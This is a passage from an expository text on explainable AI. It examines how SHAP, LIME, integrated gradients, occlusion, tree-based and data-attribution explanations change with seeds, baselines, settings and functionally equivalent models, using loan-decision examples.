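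Using the same seed for many applicants can do harm. Suppose 1,000 people have the same data, and the bank explains each refusal with ten orderings. With a fresh seed each time, about 380 letters name the wrong feature, but an auditor who averages the scores over all 1,000 people gets very close to 0.6 and 0.5. With a single shared seed, the letters are either all right or all wrong, and averaging adds no information. A bank that disliked a reason could also try other seeds until that reason disappeared. Getting x₂ ranked first would take fewer than three attempts on average.

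Every estimate from a sample depends on the draw, including opinion polls, which are not usually considered arbitrary. But pollsters publish a margin of error. Fixing a seed without reporting one hides the disagreement between runs from the user. It is better to measure the variance over many seeds first, make it small enough for the purpose, and only then fix a seed for the record.

The same goes for SHAP's background set. A bank that draws 100 customers at random and keeps using them has in effect fixed a seed. It has chosen a setting if it picks them for a reason, such as that they were recently approved and a refused applicant might fairly compare herself with them.

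## Settings that the user chooses

Changing a setting can change the explanation even after the user has averaged out the variance between runs. Whether this is a defect depends on what the setting does.

A feature's contribution depends on the baseline the user chooses. For example, if a model's score is f = 2a + 3b, an applicant with a = 5 and b = 2 scores 16. Against a baseline of zero for both features, *a* contributes 2 × 5 = 10 and *b* contributes 3 × 2 = 6. Against a customer with a = 6 and b = 1, who scores 15, *a* contributes 2 × (5 − 6) = −2 and *b* contributes 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. The top feature changes and *a*'s contribution changes sign, but both answers are correct because they explain different gaps, the applicant's 16 points above zero and her 1 point above the other customer. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values both give these numbers, so more computation would not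 bring the two answers closer.

The number of steps in integrated gradients is different because there is one right answer. The scores must add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so the user can check how close the software has come. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then flattens. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 0.993, so the only feature should score 0.993. Software that takes a single step and evaluates the gradient at the input, where the curve is almost flat, returns 0.034. The same rule gives 0.77 with 10 steps, 0.97 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000.

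Most explainers have both approximation settings and defining settings. Approximation settings, such as the number of steps, only control how closely the software approximates a fixed quantity, while defining settings, such as the baseline, change the quantity itself.

| Explainer | Approximation settings | Defining settings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Number of steps | Baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies | Strength of the noise |
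| Occlusion | Step length | Patch size, fill colour |
| LIME | Number of variations | Width of the neighbourhood, division of an image into segments |
| Sampled Shapley values | Number of orderings, size of the background set | Who belongs in the background set, marginal or conditional version |

When an explanation changes with an approximation setting, the change is error, and more computation usually reduces it. Like Hwang and colleagues, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP was steadier with a larger background set, though it did not determine the best size. Software sometimes sets the size without telling the user. According to Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, the variant of TreeSHAP that estimates marginal Shapley values uses at most 100 background cases. That can be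 far too few. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the time of day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 background cases, and from 0 to 5 with the full test set.

For some defining settings, users have a reason to prefer one value to another. A refused applicant may well want to know how she compares with approved customers, which is a reason to use them as the baseline. But 31-pixel square patches would answer any user's question as well as 29-pixel ones, so sensitivity to patch size is harder to justify than sensitivity to the baseline.

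### Heatmaps under changed settings

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was the first systematic study of how sensitive explanations are to settings. It used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and four classifiers that had all labelled those photographs correctly. Two of the classifiers were the ordinary networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two had the same designs but were trained adversarially, which teaches a network to ignore tiny distortions designed to fool it. The study covered the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, an explainer that searches for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the prediction.

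The researchers changed one setting at a time and compared the new heatmap with one made at a reference setting, using rank correlation, structural similarity and a correlation of edge patterns. They also scored the accuracy of each heatmap in three ways. Localization error measures how badly the heatmap misses the main object in the photograph. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how fast the class probability rises. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and measures how fast that probability falls. The table gives the average structural similarity, where 1 means identical heatmaps.

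| Change | GoogLeNet | ResNet | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 100 to 800 copies instead of 50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52 or 54 pixels instead of 53 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patches between 5 and 53 pixels instead of 29 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME: new seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
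| Meaningful Perturbation: new seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The number of copies in SmoothGrad is an approximation setting, so the low figures in the first row mean that the default of 50 is too few for ordinary networks. SmoothGrad's heatmaps were also highly sensitive to the strength of the noise, and using more copies would not fix this.

A one-pixel change in patch size barely altered the heatmaps but changed their accuracy scores considerably. For the two ordinary networks, the localization error of a single image had standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12, about a quarter of the average errors of 0.35 and 0.46.

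To see why patch size matters, the researchers placed a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels covered too little of it to change the prediction, so the heatmaps were blank. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches produced heatmaps that marked an area bigger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object the network relies on, which the user doesn't know in advance.

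Meaningful Perturbation was sensitive to the number of search iterations. The search may not settle for an ordinary network, even though the iteration count ought to be an approximation setting. On a photograph of a couch, the mask for an ordinary ResNet looked stable at iterations 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at 289, 319 and 449. The mask for the adversarially trained ResNet settled after about ten iterations. A larger blur radius scattered the heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet and smoothed those for the adversarially trained one.

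Bansal and colleagues then asked which settings affect accuracy most. Changing the number of segments into which LIME divides an image affected the Insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of iterations affected the score 74 times as much as the seed did, and the blur radius affected it 16.6 times as much.

These ratios are easy to misread because they compare averages over the whole set of photographs. A new seed raises the score of some images and lowers that of others, so its effects largely cancel in the average, whereas a change in the number of segments can shift all the scores together. For a single image, LIME's seed moved the Insertion score by about 0.04. If the effects are independent between images, averaging over 1,735 of them reduces that by a factor of about 42. On this estimate, the shift from the number of segments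 would be roughly three times as large as the seed's effect on one image, compared with a ratio of 130 for the averages. Average accuracy scores, which researchers commonly report, can hide the problem for the same reason. LIME's average hardly changes with the seed, although the heatmap a user receives for a particular photograph may change completely.

Adversarial training made most explanations steadier. Across the four settings and three accuracy measures the researchers compared, scores varied 2.4 times less for the adversarially trained networks. Their gradients also changed much less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But LIME and occlusion did not benefit consistently, probably because these networks had learned to ignore distortions of individual pixels but not the removal of whole patches. The adversarially trained networks also classified fewer of ImageNet's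 validation images correctly (51% and 56%, against 69% and 76% for the ordinary networks).

Smoothing can also mislead a user who sees only the cleaned-up heatmaps into thinking two networks are more alike than their gradients suggest. As the number of copies in SmoothGrad rose from 0 to 800, the heatmaps for an ordinary network became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of its adversarially trained counterpart. Guided backpropagation, another technique for cleaning up gradients, raised the structural similarity between the two ResNets' heatmaps from 0.24 to 0.38. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the network, not of the network that made the prediction. The blurred version could well behave more like a network trained to ignore small distortions, so the resemblance may be partly real.

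### What to compare with

The baseline is the most disputed of the defining settings. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that changing the baseline from zero to the average input can reverse the sign that integrated gradients gives to most features. The baseline also affects accuracy scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with DiffID, a benchmark where higher is better. The score was 0.16 with a black image as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

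With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network relies on it, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images. But no other baseline is right everywhere. According to *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025), no rigorous theory defines the best one for an arbitrary input. Picking the baseline with the highest accuracy score doesn't solve this either, because tests such as Insertion and Deletion need a filler for the missing pixels, and their scores depend heavily on which filler is used.

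Following Sturmfels and colleagues, *FRInGe* (2026) attributes the difficulty to each baseline defining a missing feature differently. In a photograph, the meaning of "missing" is unclear because a missing pixel could be black, grey or blurred. A loan applicant is usually compared with other people, so one can ask which people the baseline represents.

Merrick and Taly used a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club. The model gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. They explained the score first by comparing the applicant with all applicants, and then with only those the model would accept.

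| Feature | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ratio of debt to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The top feature is the same in both comparisons, but the last three features appear irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants. Merrick and Taly prefer the comparison with accepted applicants, because someone who asks why she was refused wants to know how she differs from people who were accepted, not from others who were refused.

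A carelessly chosen background can base an explanation on a comparison that nobody would want to make. The same paper also examined a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars. One version of the Shapley value fills in unknown features by drawing every possible value with equal probability. Under that version, the explanation for one person attributed almost everything to capital gains. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but nearly all the artificial people used for comparison had some.

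A user who averages over many baselines still has to choose which baselines to include. Expected gradients, for example, averages integrated gradients over baselines that are usually drawn from the data. In the example at the start of this section, averaging the two explanations gives 4 for *a* and 4.5 for *b*, the same explanation that a single baseline customer with a = 3 and b = 0.5 would give. Averages can also hide large effects of opposite sign. In the bicycle model, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals on average, but it had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

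An all-zero background makes a linear model look simple, but *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out that choosing it requires knowing that zero means absence for that model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average used as a baseline may be a state that the physical system never reaches. The same paper still counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear which question the explanation answers.

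### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ in how they define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known:

$$v_M(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_C(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where x_S holds the known values and S̄ is the set of unknown features. The marginal version averages over everyone, the conditional version only over people who share the known values.

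Suppose a model has two features and returns the first, f = x₁. In the data, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always agree. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to 0.5. In the marginal version, learning x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. In the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Averaging over the two orderings gives each feature 0.25, although the model never uses x₂.

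Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue that the conditional version is wrong. They distinguish observing a value from setting it. A program's inputs cause its output, so to measure an input's effect one should set it to the applicant's value and let the other inputs vary as before. The expected output after this intervention is v_M(S). The argument concerns only the numbers fed into the program, so it doesn't depend on how income and education influence each other in the world. The original SHAP paper had proposed the conditional version and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to improve on it were misguided.

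The difference matters for detecting discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a model for hiring furniture movers that accepts every man and no woman. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, including all the good lifters. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional version gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, as if the model relied equally on both. The marginal version gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting ability.

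The standard objection to the marginal version is that it combines features into impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data contains no such people, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. Liu and colleagues side with Janzing and colleagues, and note that someone who wants to understand a model may also want to know how it behaves outside its training data. That is a fair answer for an auditor, but less so for an applicant whose letter depends on how the model handles impossible cases.

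Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general. For a linear model, the marginal score of feature *i* is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average. The conditional version divides credit among correlated features. In one of their examples, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature equals 1 and every average equals 0, so the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with equal variances and correlation ρ, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so at perfect correlation x₂ and x₃ get 2.5 each.

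They tested each version on a task meant to suit it. For the marginal version, they trained a model of loan defaults on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced them one by one with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. They recognise that this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score equals the change in output when a feature is replaced with its average. But that change is also what an applicant needs to know, since improving a feature that the model ignores won't get her the loan.

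For the conditional version, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because genes that the lasso had dropped could still get credit. However, marginal scores did about as well when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. Changing the model may therefore work better than changing the explainer, even when the aim is to learn about the world.

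The conditional version can also show that a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body mass index. Conditional scores still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with the features that the model does use. A lender can use these scores to detect that its model depends indirectly on a protected trait it has removed from the data, but the scores can't identify which of the remaining features is responsible.

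*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, which uses the causal relationships among the features. In a linear example with two features, its scores equal the marginal ones if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other in a cycle. The method needs a causal diagram, which a bank rarely has. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of approach a source of controversy.

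This weakens a common defence of Shapley values, that they are the only scores to satisfy certain axioms. The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that the available choices give such different results that uniqueness loses its meaning.

### Scores for training examples

Data attribution scores training examples instead of features, estimating how much each one contributed to a prediction. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of data attribution settings. It covered influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra on handwritten digits, small photographs and text.

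An influence function estimates the effect of training example zᵢ on the output for a test example z′ as

$$\tau(z',z_i)=-\nabla_\theta f(z')^\top\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the training loss on one example and H for the curvature of the total loss. The first gradient measures how the output responds to the parameters, and the last how the training example pulls on them. The user adds the regularization term λ because H alone may be impossible to invert.

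To evaluate a method, the researchers retrained the model 50 times on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up its examples' scores, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the outputs of the retrained models. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this correlation for one version of influence functions. The best settings also varied between tasks. Computing the scores from the model after five rounds of training worked best for the digits but poorly for the photographs.

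Settings also interacted. TRAK saves computation by compressing the gradients to fewer dimensions, and its developers had been puzzled that keeping more dimensions could make the results worse. Wang and colleagues found that this happened when λ was too small. With a well-chosen λ, more dimensions helped, so varying one setting at a time would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Changing λ, unlike changing a baseline, doesn't change the question an explanation answers. Everyone who uses these methods wants to predict what retraining would do, so some values of λ are better than others, and sensitivity to λ is a weakness. Good values are hard to find because checking one can require retraining hundreds or thousands of models. Wang and colleagues derived an indicator for choosing λ without retraining, and it worked well on several methods and tasks. However, their study measured accuracy, not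 agreement between settings. Two equally accurate settings might still lead to different training examples being ranked as most influential.

### Looking for a stable region

The usual test for setting sensitivity is a sweep, in which the user explains the same input at a series of settings and measures how similar the explanations are. DFKI's metrics catalogue describes an extension by Graziani and colleagues, who gradually increase a setting and look for the point beyond which the explanations stop changing. This method is sound for an approximation setting if the procedure converges, but the search in Meaningful Perturbation did not always converge.

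For a defining setting, one can measure how fast the explanation moves. Zhao and colleagues do this for the width of LIME's neighbourhood. If h(l) is the list of scores at width *l*, they consider the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert h(l_1)-h(l_2)\rVert}{|l_1-l_2|}$$

for pairs of widths drawn at random from a plausible range. A few trials, for example with cross-validation, are enough to set that range, they say, but no effective method exists for finding the best width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that the width changes LIME's explanations substantially and that no criterion for choosing it is widely accepted. *Green LIME* (2025) also describes the matter as still under discussion.

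The result of a sweep also depends on the input. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives an example with a single relevant feature, where one class occupies a band between two regions of the other. LIME's scores are the same for a narrow and a wide neighbourhood deep inside a region, but differ greatly near the edge of the band. A test on a few clear-cut applicants could therefore miss instability in the explanations for borderline applicants.

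An explanation can be stable across a range of settings and still be wrong. In the experiment with the large tennis ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all produced blank heatmaps, which agreed perfectly but wrongly implied that no part of the image mattered. LIME has a similar problem, since Visani and colleagues found a trade-off between steady coefficients and a close fit.

A stable answer can also be correct for a narrower question than the user had in mind. In the earlier example, the credit score stops rising at an income of 50 thousand dollars. For an applicant who earns 80 thousand, a line fitted to incomes within 5, 15 or 30 thousand of hers has a slope of zero. A line fitted evenly to all incomes from 0 to 160 thousand has a slope of 0.23 points per thousand dollars. The sweep would favour zero, which correctly describes the effect of small changes in her income but wrongly suggests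 that income did not help her score.

### Declaring the question

Bansal and colleagues want explanations to stay the same when arbitrary settings change. This is reasonable for seeds and patch sizes, but for baselines it would rule out correct answers. An explainer that returned the same scores for f = 2a + 3b with either customer as the baseline would be wrong for at least one of them. Sarpong and Commey therefore call dependence on a baseline "the correct behaviour", and count it as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true explanation.

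Research on how people explain things to each other supports this view. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by Miller, who found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Merrick and Taly build their method on this finding and ask the user to choose the comparison before computing anything. In their example, a student asks why an essay got a B+, and the useful comparison is with essays that got an A− rather than with all the essays.

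A lender that states its baseline could still have tried several and kept the one that produces the least embarrassing reason. The choice therefore also needs a justification that someone could have given before seeing the scores, and the lender should use the same baseline for every applicant in the same position. A regulator could go further and prescribe the comparison group.

Declaring the setting helps less for patch size or LIME's neighbourhood, because the user usually has no reason for choosing one value over another. Reporting a patch size of 29 pixels lets someone else reproduce the heatmap but doesn't make it more informative than the one at 41 pixels. Once the user has ruled out settings that plainly fail, such as patches too small to hide any part of the ball that mattered, it is more honest to show the explanation at several of the remaining settings and rely only on the features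 that stand out in all of them.

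## Models that compute the same function

Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. For example, a bank's engineers might reorder the questions in a decision tree, or merge two layers of a neural network into one, without changing the score of any possible applicant. Implementation invariance requires the old and new models to have the same explanations.

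Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed this requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which also introduced integrated gradients. They give two arguments for it, one based on the meaning of "attribution" and the other on training.

Attributing an output means assigning credit or blame for it to the input features. This definition does not involve the model's internal details, so those details should not affect the attributions. Networks also often have more parameters than they need to represent their function, so different sets of parameters can give the same function. In a network of ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Training may end at any of these equivalent sets of parameters, depending for instance on the random starting point, and the explanation should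 not depend on which one it reaches.

The argument from meaning is weaker than it seems, because someone who wants to know how a network arrived at its output can ask for something other than an attribution. The argument from training assumes that the difference between the two networks is unimportant, which is hard to dispute when that difference comes from a random starting point. A refused loan applicant has a more practical reason to want the axiom. Two equivalent networks would make the same decision on any application she submitted, so a difference between their refusal letters can't help her get the loan.

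### Why gradients pass and finite differences fail

Partial derivatives depend only on the outputs near the input, so functionally equivalent networks have the same gradient wherever it exists. Software computes the gradient from the network's internals with the chain rule, ∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂x, but the result does not depend on the choice of intermediate quantity *h*. Integrated gradients accumulate gradients along a line, so they satisfy the axiom too.

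As an exception, equivalent networks can get different integrated gradients scores when the path runs along a crease in the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that the attribution for max(x₁, x₂) is undefined on a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the partial derivatives are undefined all along it. Software still returns scores, usually by treating the derivative of a ReLU at zero as zero. A network that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ then gets the scores (0, 1), while an equivalent network that computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gets (1, 0). Continuous features rarely land exactly on a crease, but features that take only the values 0 and 1 easily can.

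DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are explainers that pass a network's output back to the inputs one layer at a time. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then gives each unit a multiplier equal to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. LRP divides each unit's share of the network's output among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Both use large steps instead of slopes at a point, so they can credit a feature where the function is flat.

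Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure of both methods to the chain rule, which does not hold in general for finite differences. It does hold when a single quantity passes through a single intermediate one, because the intermediate change cancels:

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x}=\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta x}$$

The trouble starts when a unit combines several inputs. Its multiplier is then an average slope over a step in which all of them changed together, and DeepLIFT applies that one slope to each of them. The paper's appendix gives two networks for which this matters:

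$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the two outer ReLUs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. Both output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1).

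Along the straight line from baseline to input, the output is 0 for the first half, and the gradient is (1, −1) over the second half. Integrated gradients therefore attribute 1.5 (half of 3) to x₁ and −0.5 (half of −1) to x₂ for both networks.

For *f*, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives the outer unit a multiplier of ½, which turns the contributions of 3 and −1 into 1.5 and −0.5. For *g*, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from 0 to 2 as x₁ rises from 0 to 3, and the outer unit's multiplier is 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

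| Explainer | Scores for *f* | Scores for *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constants get no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constants get a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Both networks have a threshold that cancels part of the increase. In *f*, the threshold comes after the two features are combined, so DeepLIFT divides the reduction between them. In *g*, the threshold is in a unit whose only input is x₁, so DeepLIFT assigns the whole reduction to x₁.

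Whether LRP breaks the axiom depends on how it treats the constants inside the ReLUs, as the last row of the table shows. If the constants receive their proportional share of the credit, the scores for the features agree. With this treatment, LRP scores equal gradient times input for any network built from weighted sums and ReLUs.

Explainers that satisfy the axiom can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". They argued that only integrated gradients satisfy certain further axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim using different axioms.

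### Explainers that only query the model

Occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values use only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. If such an explainer runs on two equivalent models with the same settings, seed and baseline or background data, its first query is the same for both and returns the same output. Each later query depends only on those shared conditions and earlier outputs, so it is also the same for both models. The two explanations are therefore identical, even if the explainer draws few samples.

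Implementation invariance is the axiom that models computing the same function should get the same explanations. If an explainer samples at random and uses a different seed for each model, the scores of two such models differ by as much as two runs on one model would, which is easy to mistake for a violation of the axiom. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) presents an explainer that approximates integrated gradients from queries alone, and proves that it satisfies the axiom, but only in a probabilistic sense, given enough samples. This qualification matters when each model gets its own random draws. With shared draws, the scores would agree exactly after just ten queries, though they might still be far from the integrated gradients.

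### Two trees for one rule

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both an adequate income (x₁ = 1) and a clean credit record (x₂ = 1). Of 100 past applicants, 40 had both, 40 had neither, 10 had only an adequate income and 10 had only a clean record. One decision tree tests income first and then, if it is adequate, the credit record. Another tests them in the opposite order. Both trees output 1 for applicants who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

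TreeSHAP computes Shapley values from the model's expected output when only some features are known. At a split on a known feature, its path-dependent variant follows the branch that matches the feature's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of the split's training cases that went down it. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, point out that this weighting treats the splitting feature as independent of the others.

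Take an applicant with both an adequate income and a clean record, and the income-first tree. If nothing is known, half of the cases pass the first split and 40 of those 50 pass the second, so the expected output is 0.4. If only the income is known, TreeSHAP follows that branch and weights the second split by 40/50, which gives 0.8. If only the record is known, it weights the first split by 50/100 and then follows the branch for a clean record, which gives 0.5. The scores are

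$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.4)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.45,\qquad \varphi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.4)+(1-0.8)\bigr]=0.15$$

For the record-first tree, the two scores change places.

| | Income-first tree | Record-first tree | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only income known | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only record known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
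| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for income | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score for record | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Marginal and conditional Shapley values both give the two features equal credit, for either tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP mixes the marginal and conditional approaches. In the income-first tree, the counts at the second split come only from applicants with an adequate income, so knowing the income yields the conditional figure of 0.8. The counts at the first split come from everyone, so knowing the record yields the marginal figure of 0.5. Which feature gets the conditional figure depends on the layout of the tree. This would not happen if income and record were independent.

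Liu and colleagues prove that some pairs of trees with identical outputs get different path-dependent values. More data doesn't remove the difference, since a million applicants in the same proportions as in the example would again produce 0.45 and 0.15. Liu and colleagues call this dependence on a model's internals "concerning" when the aim is to explain a black box. Two popular libraries for tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM, use the path-dependent variant.

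Filom and colleagues give a similar proof in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. They construct two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well at their splits, yet TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first for each tree on a non-negligible part of the data. The paper also derives a formula that calculates marginal Shapley values for certain symmetric trees from their internal parameters, so an explainer can use a model's structure to save time without the structure affecting the explanation.

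Equivalent trees are common in practice. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) listed all the trees of depth three or less that came close to the best achievable balance of accuracy and size on four datasets, then counted how many different functions these trees compute. The middle column leaves out trees with a final split that leads to the same prediction on both sides.

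| Prediction task | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless splits | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest within two years | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Accepting a coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Quality of a wine | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Malignancy of a breast tumour | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

The same paper shows that Gini importance, a standard measure of how much a tree relies on each feature overall, also depends on the tree's layout. For a rule that requires two independent features to be 1, each 1 half the time, the feature lower in the tree gets twice the importance of the one at the top. In a version with ten required features and two irrelevant ones, three equivalent trees gave very different importances, and one of the required features scored close to zero, much like the irrelevant ones.

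### Reasons read off a tree

A simple way to explain a tree's decision is to list the conditions on the path that led to it. In the earlier example, a bank refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default. If its tree tests income first, an applicant with an adequate income and a recent default would be told that the bank refused her because her income was adequate and she had defaulted. The income condition is redundant, since the default alone is enough for refusal. An equivalent tree that tests defaults first would give only the default as the reason. The running example in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) has the same logical structure, and the paper cites earlier work showing that path explanations can be arbitrarily redundant.

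Logic-based explanations avoid this by starting from the function instead of the tree. Let κ be the function that assigns each input its class, and let A be some of the feature values of the input to be explained. A is a sufficient reason for the class *c* if

$$\text{for every input } y:\quad y \text{ agrees with } A \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(y)=c$$

If no value can be dropped from A without losing this property, A is an abductive explanation, also called a prime implicant. The definition depends only on κ, so functionally equivalent models have exactly the same abductive explanations, even if one is a tree and the other is a neural network.

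But a single decision can have several minimal reasons. An applicant with both a low income and a recent default has two. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes in which one decision has at least 2ʳ minimal reasons. A tree with 21 features and 63 nodes therefore has a decision with at least 1,024. The bank can't list them all in a letter, so it needs a rule for choosing, and a badly chosen rule can make the explanation depend on the implementation again.

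One option is to rewrite the model as the shortest possible list of sufficient reasons and to quote whichever reason on that list applies. McTavish and colleagues do this for decision trees. The difficulty, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out, is that there may be more than one shortest list. Take a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 unless all three have the same value. Three reasons are enough to cover every case with output 1, and there are two ways to choose them:

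- x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0; x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0; x₃ = 1 and x₁ = 0
- x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0; x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0; x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0

For the input (1, 0, 0), the upper list gives the reason "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0", and the lower list gives "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0". McTavish and colleagues prevent such differences by sorting the candidate reasons and making every later step deterministic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that ordinary programming languages guarantee this. Even where the method works, the choice of reason is only a convention, like a fixed seed.

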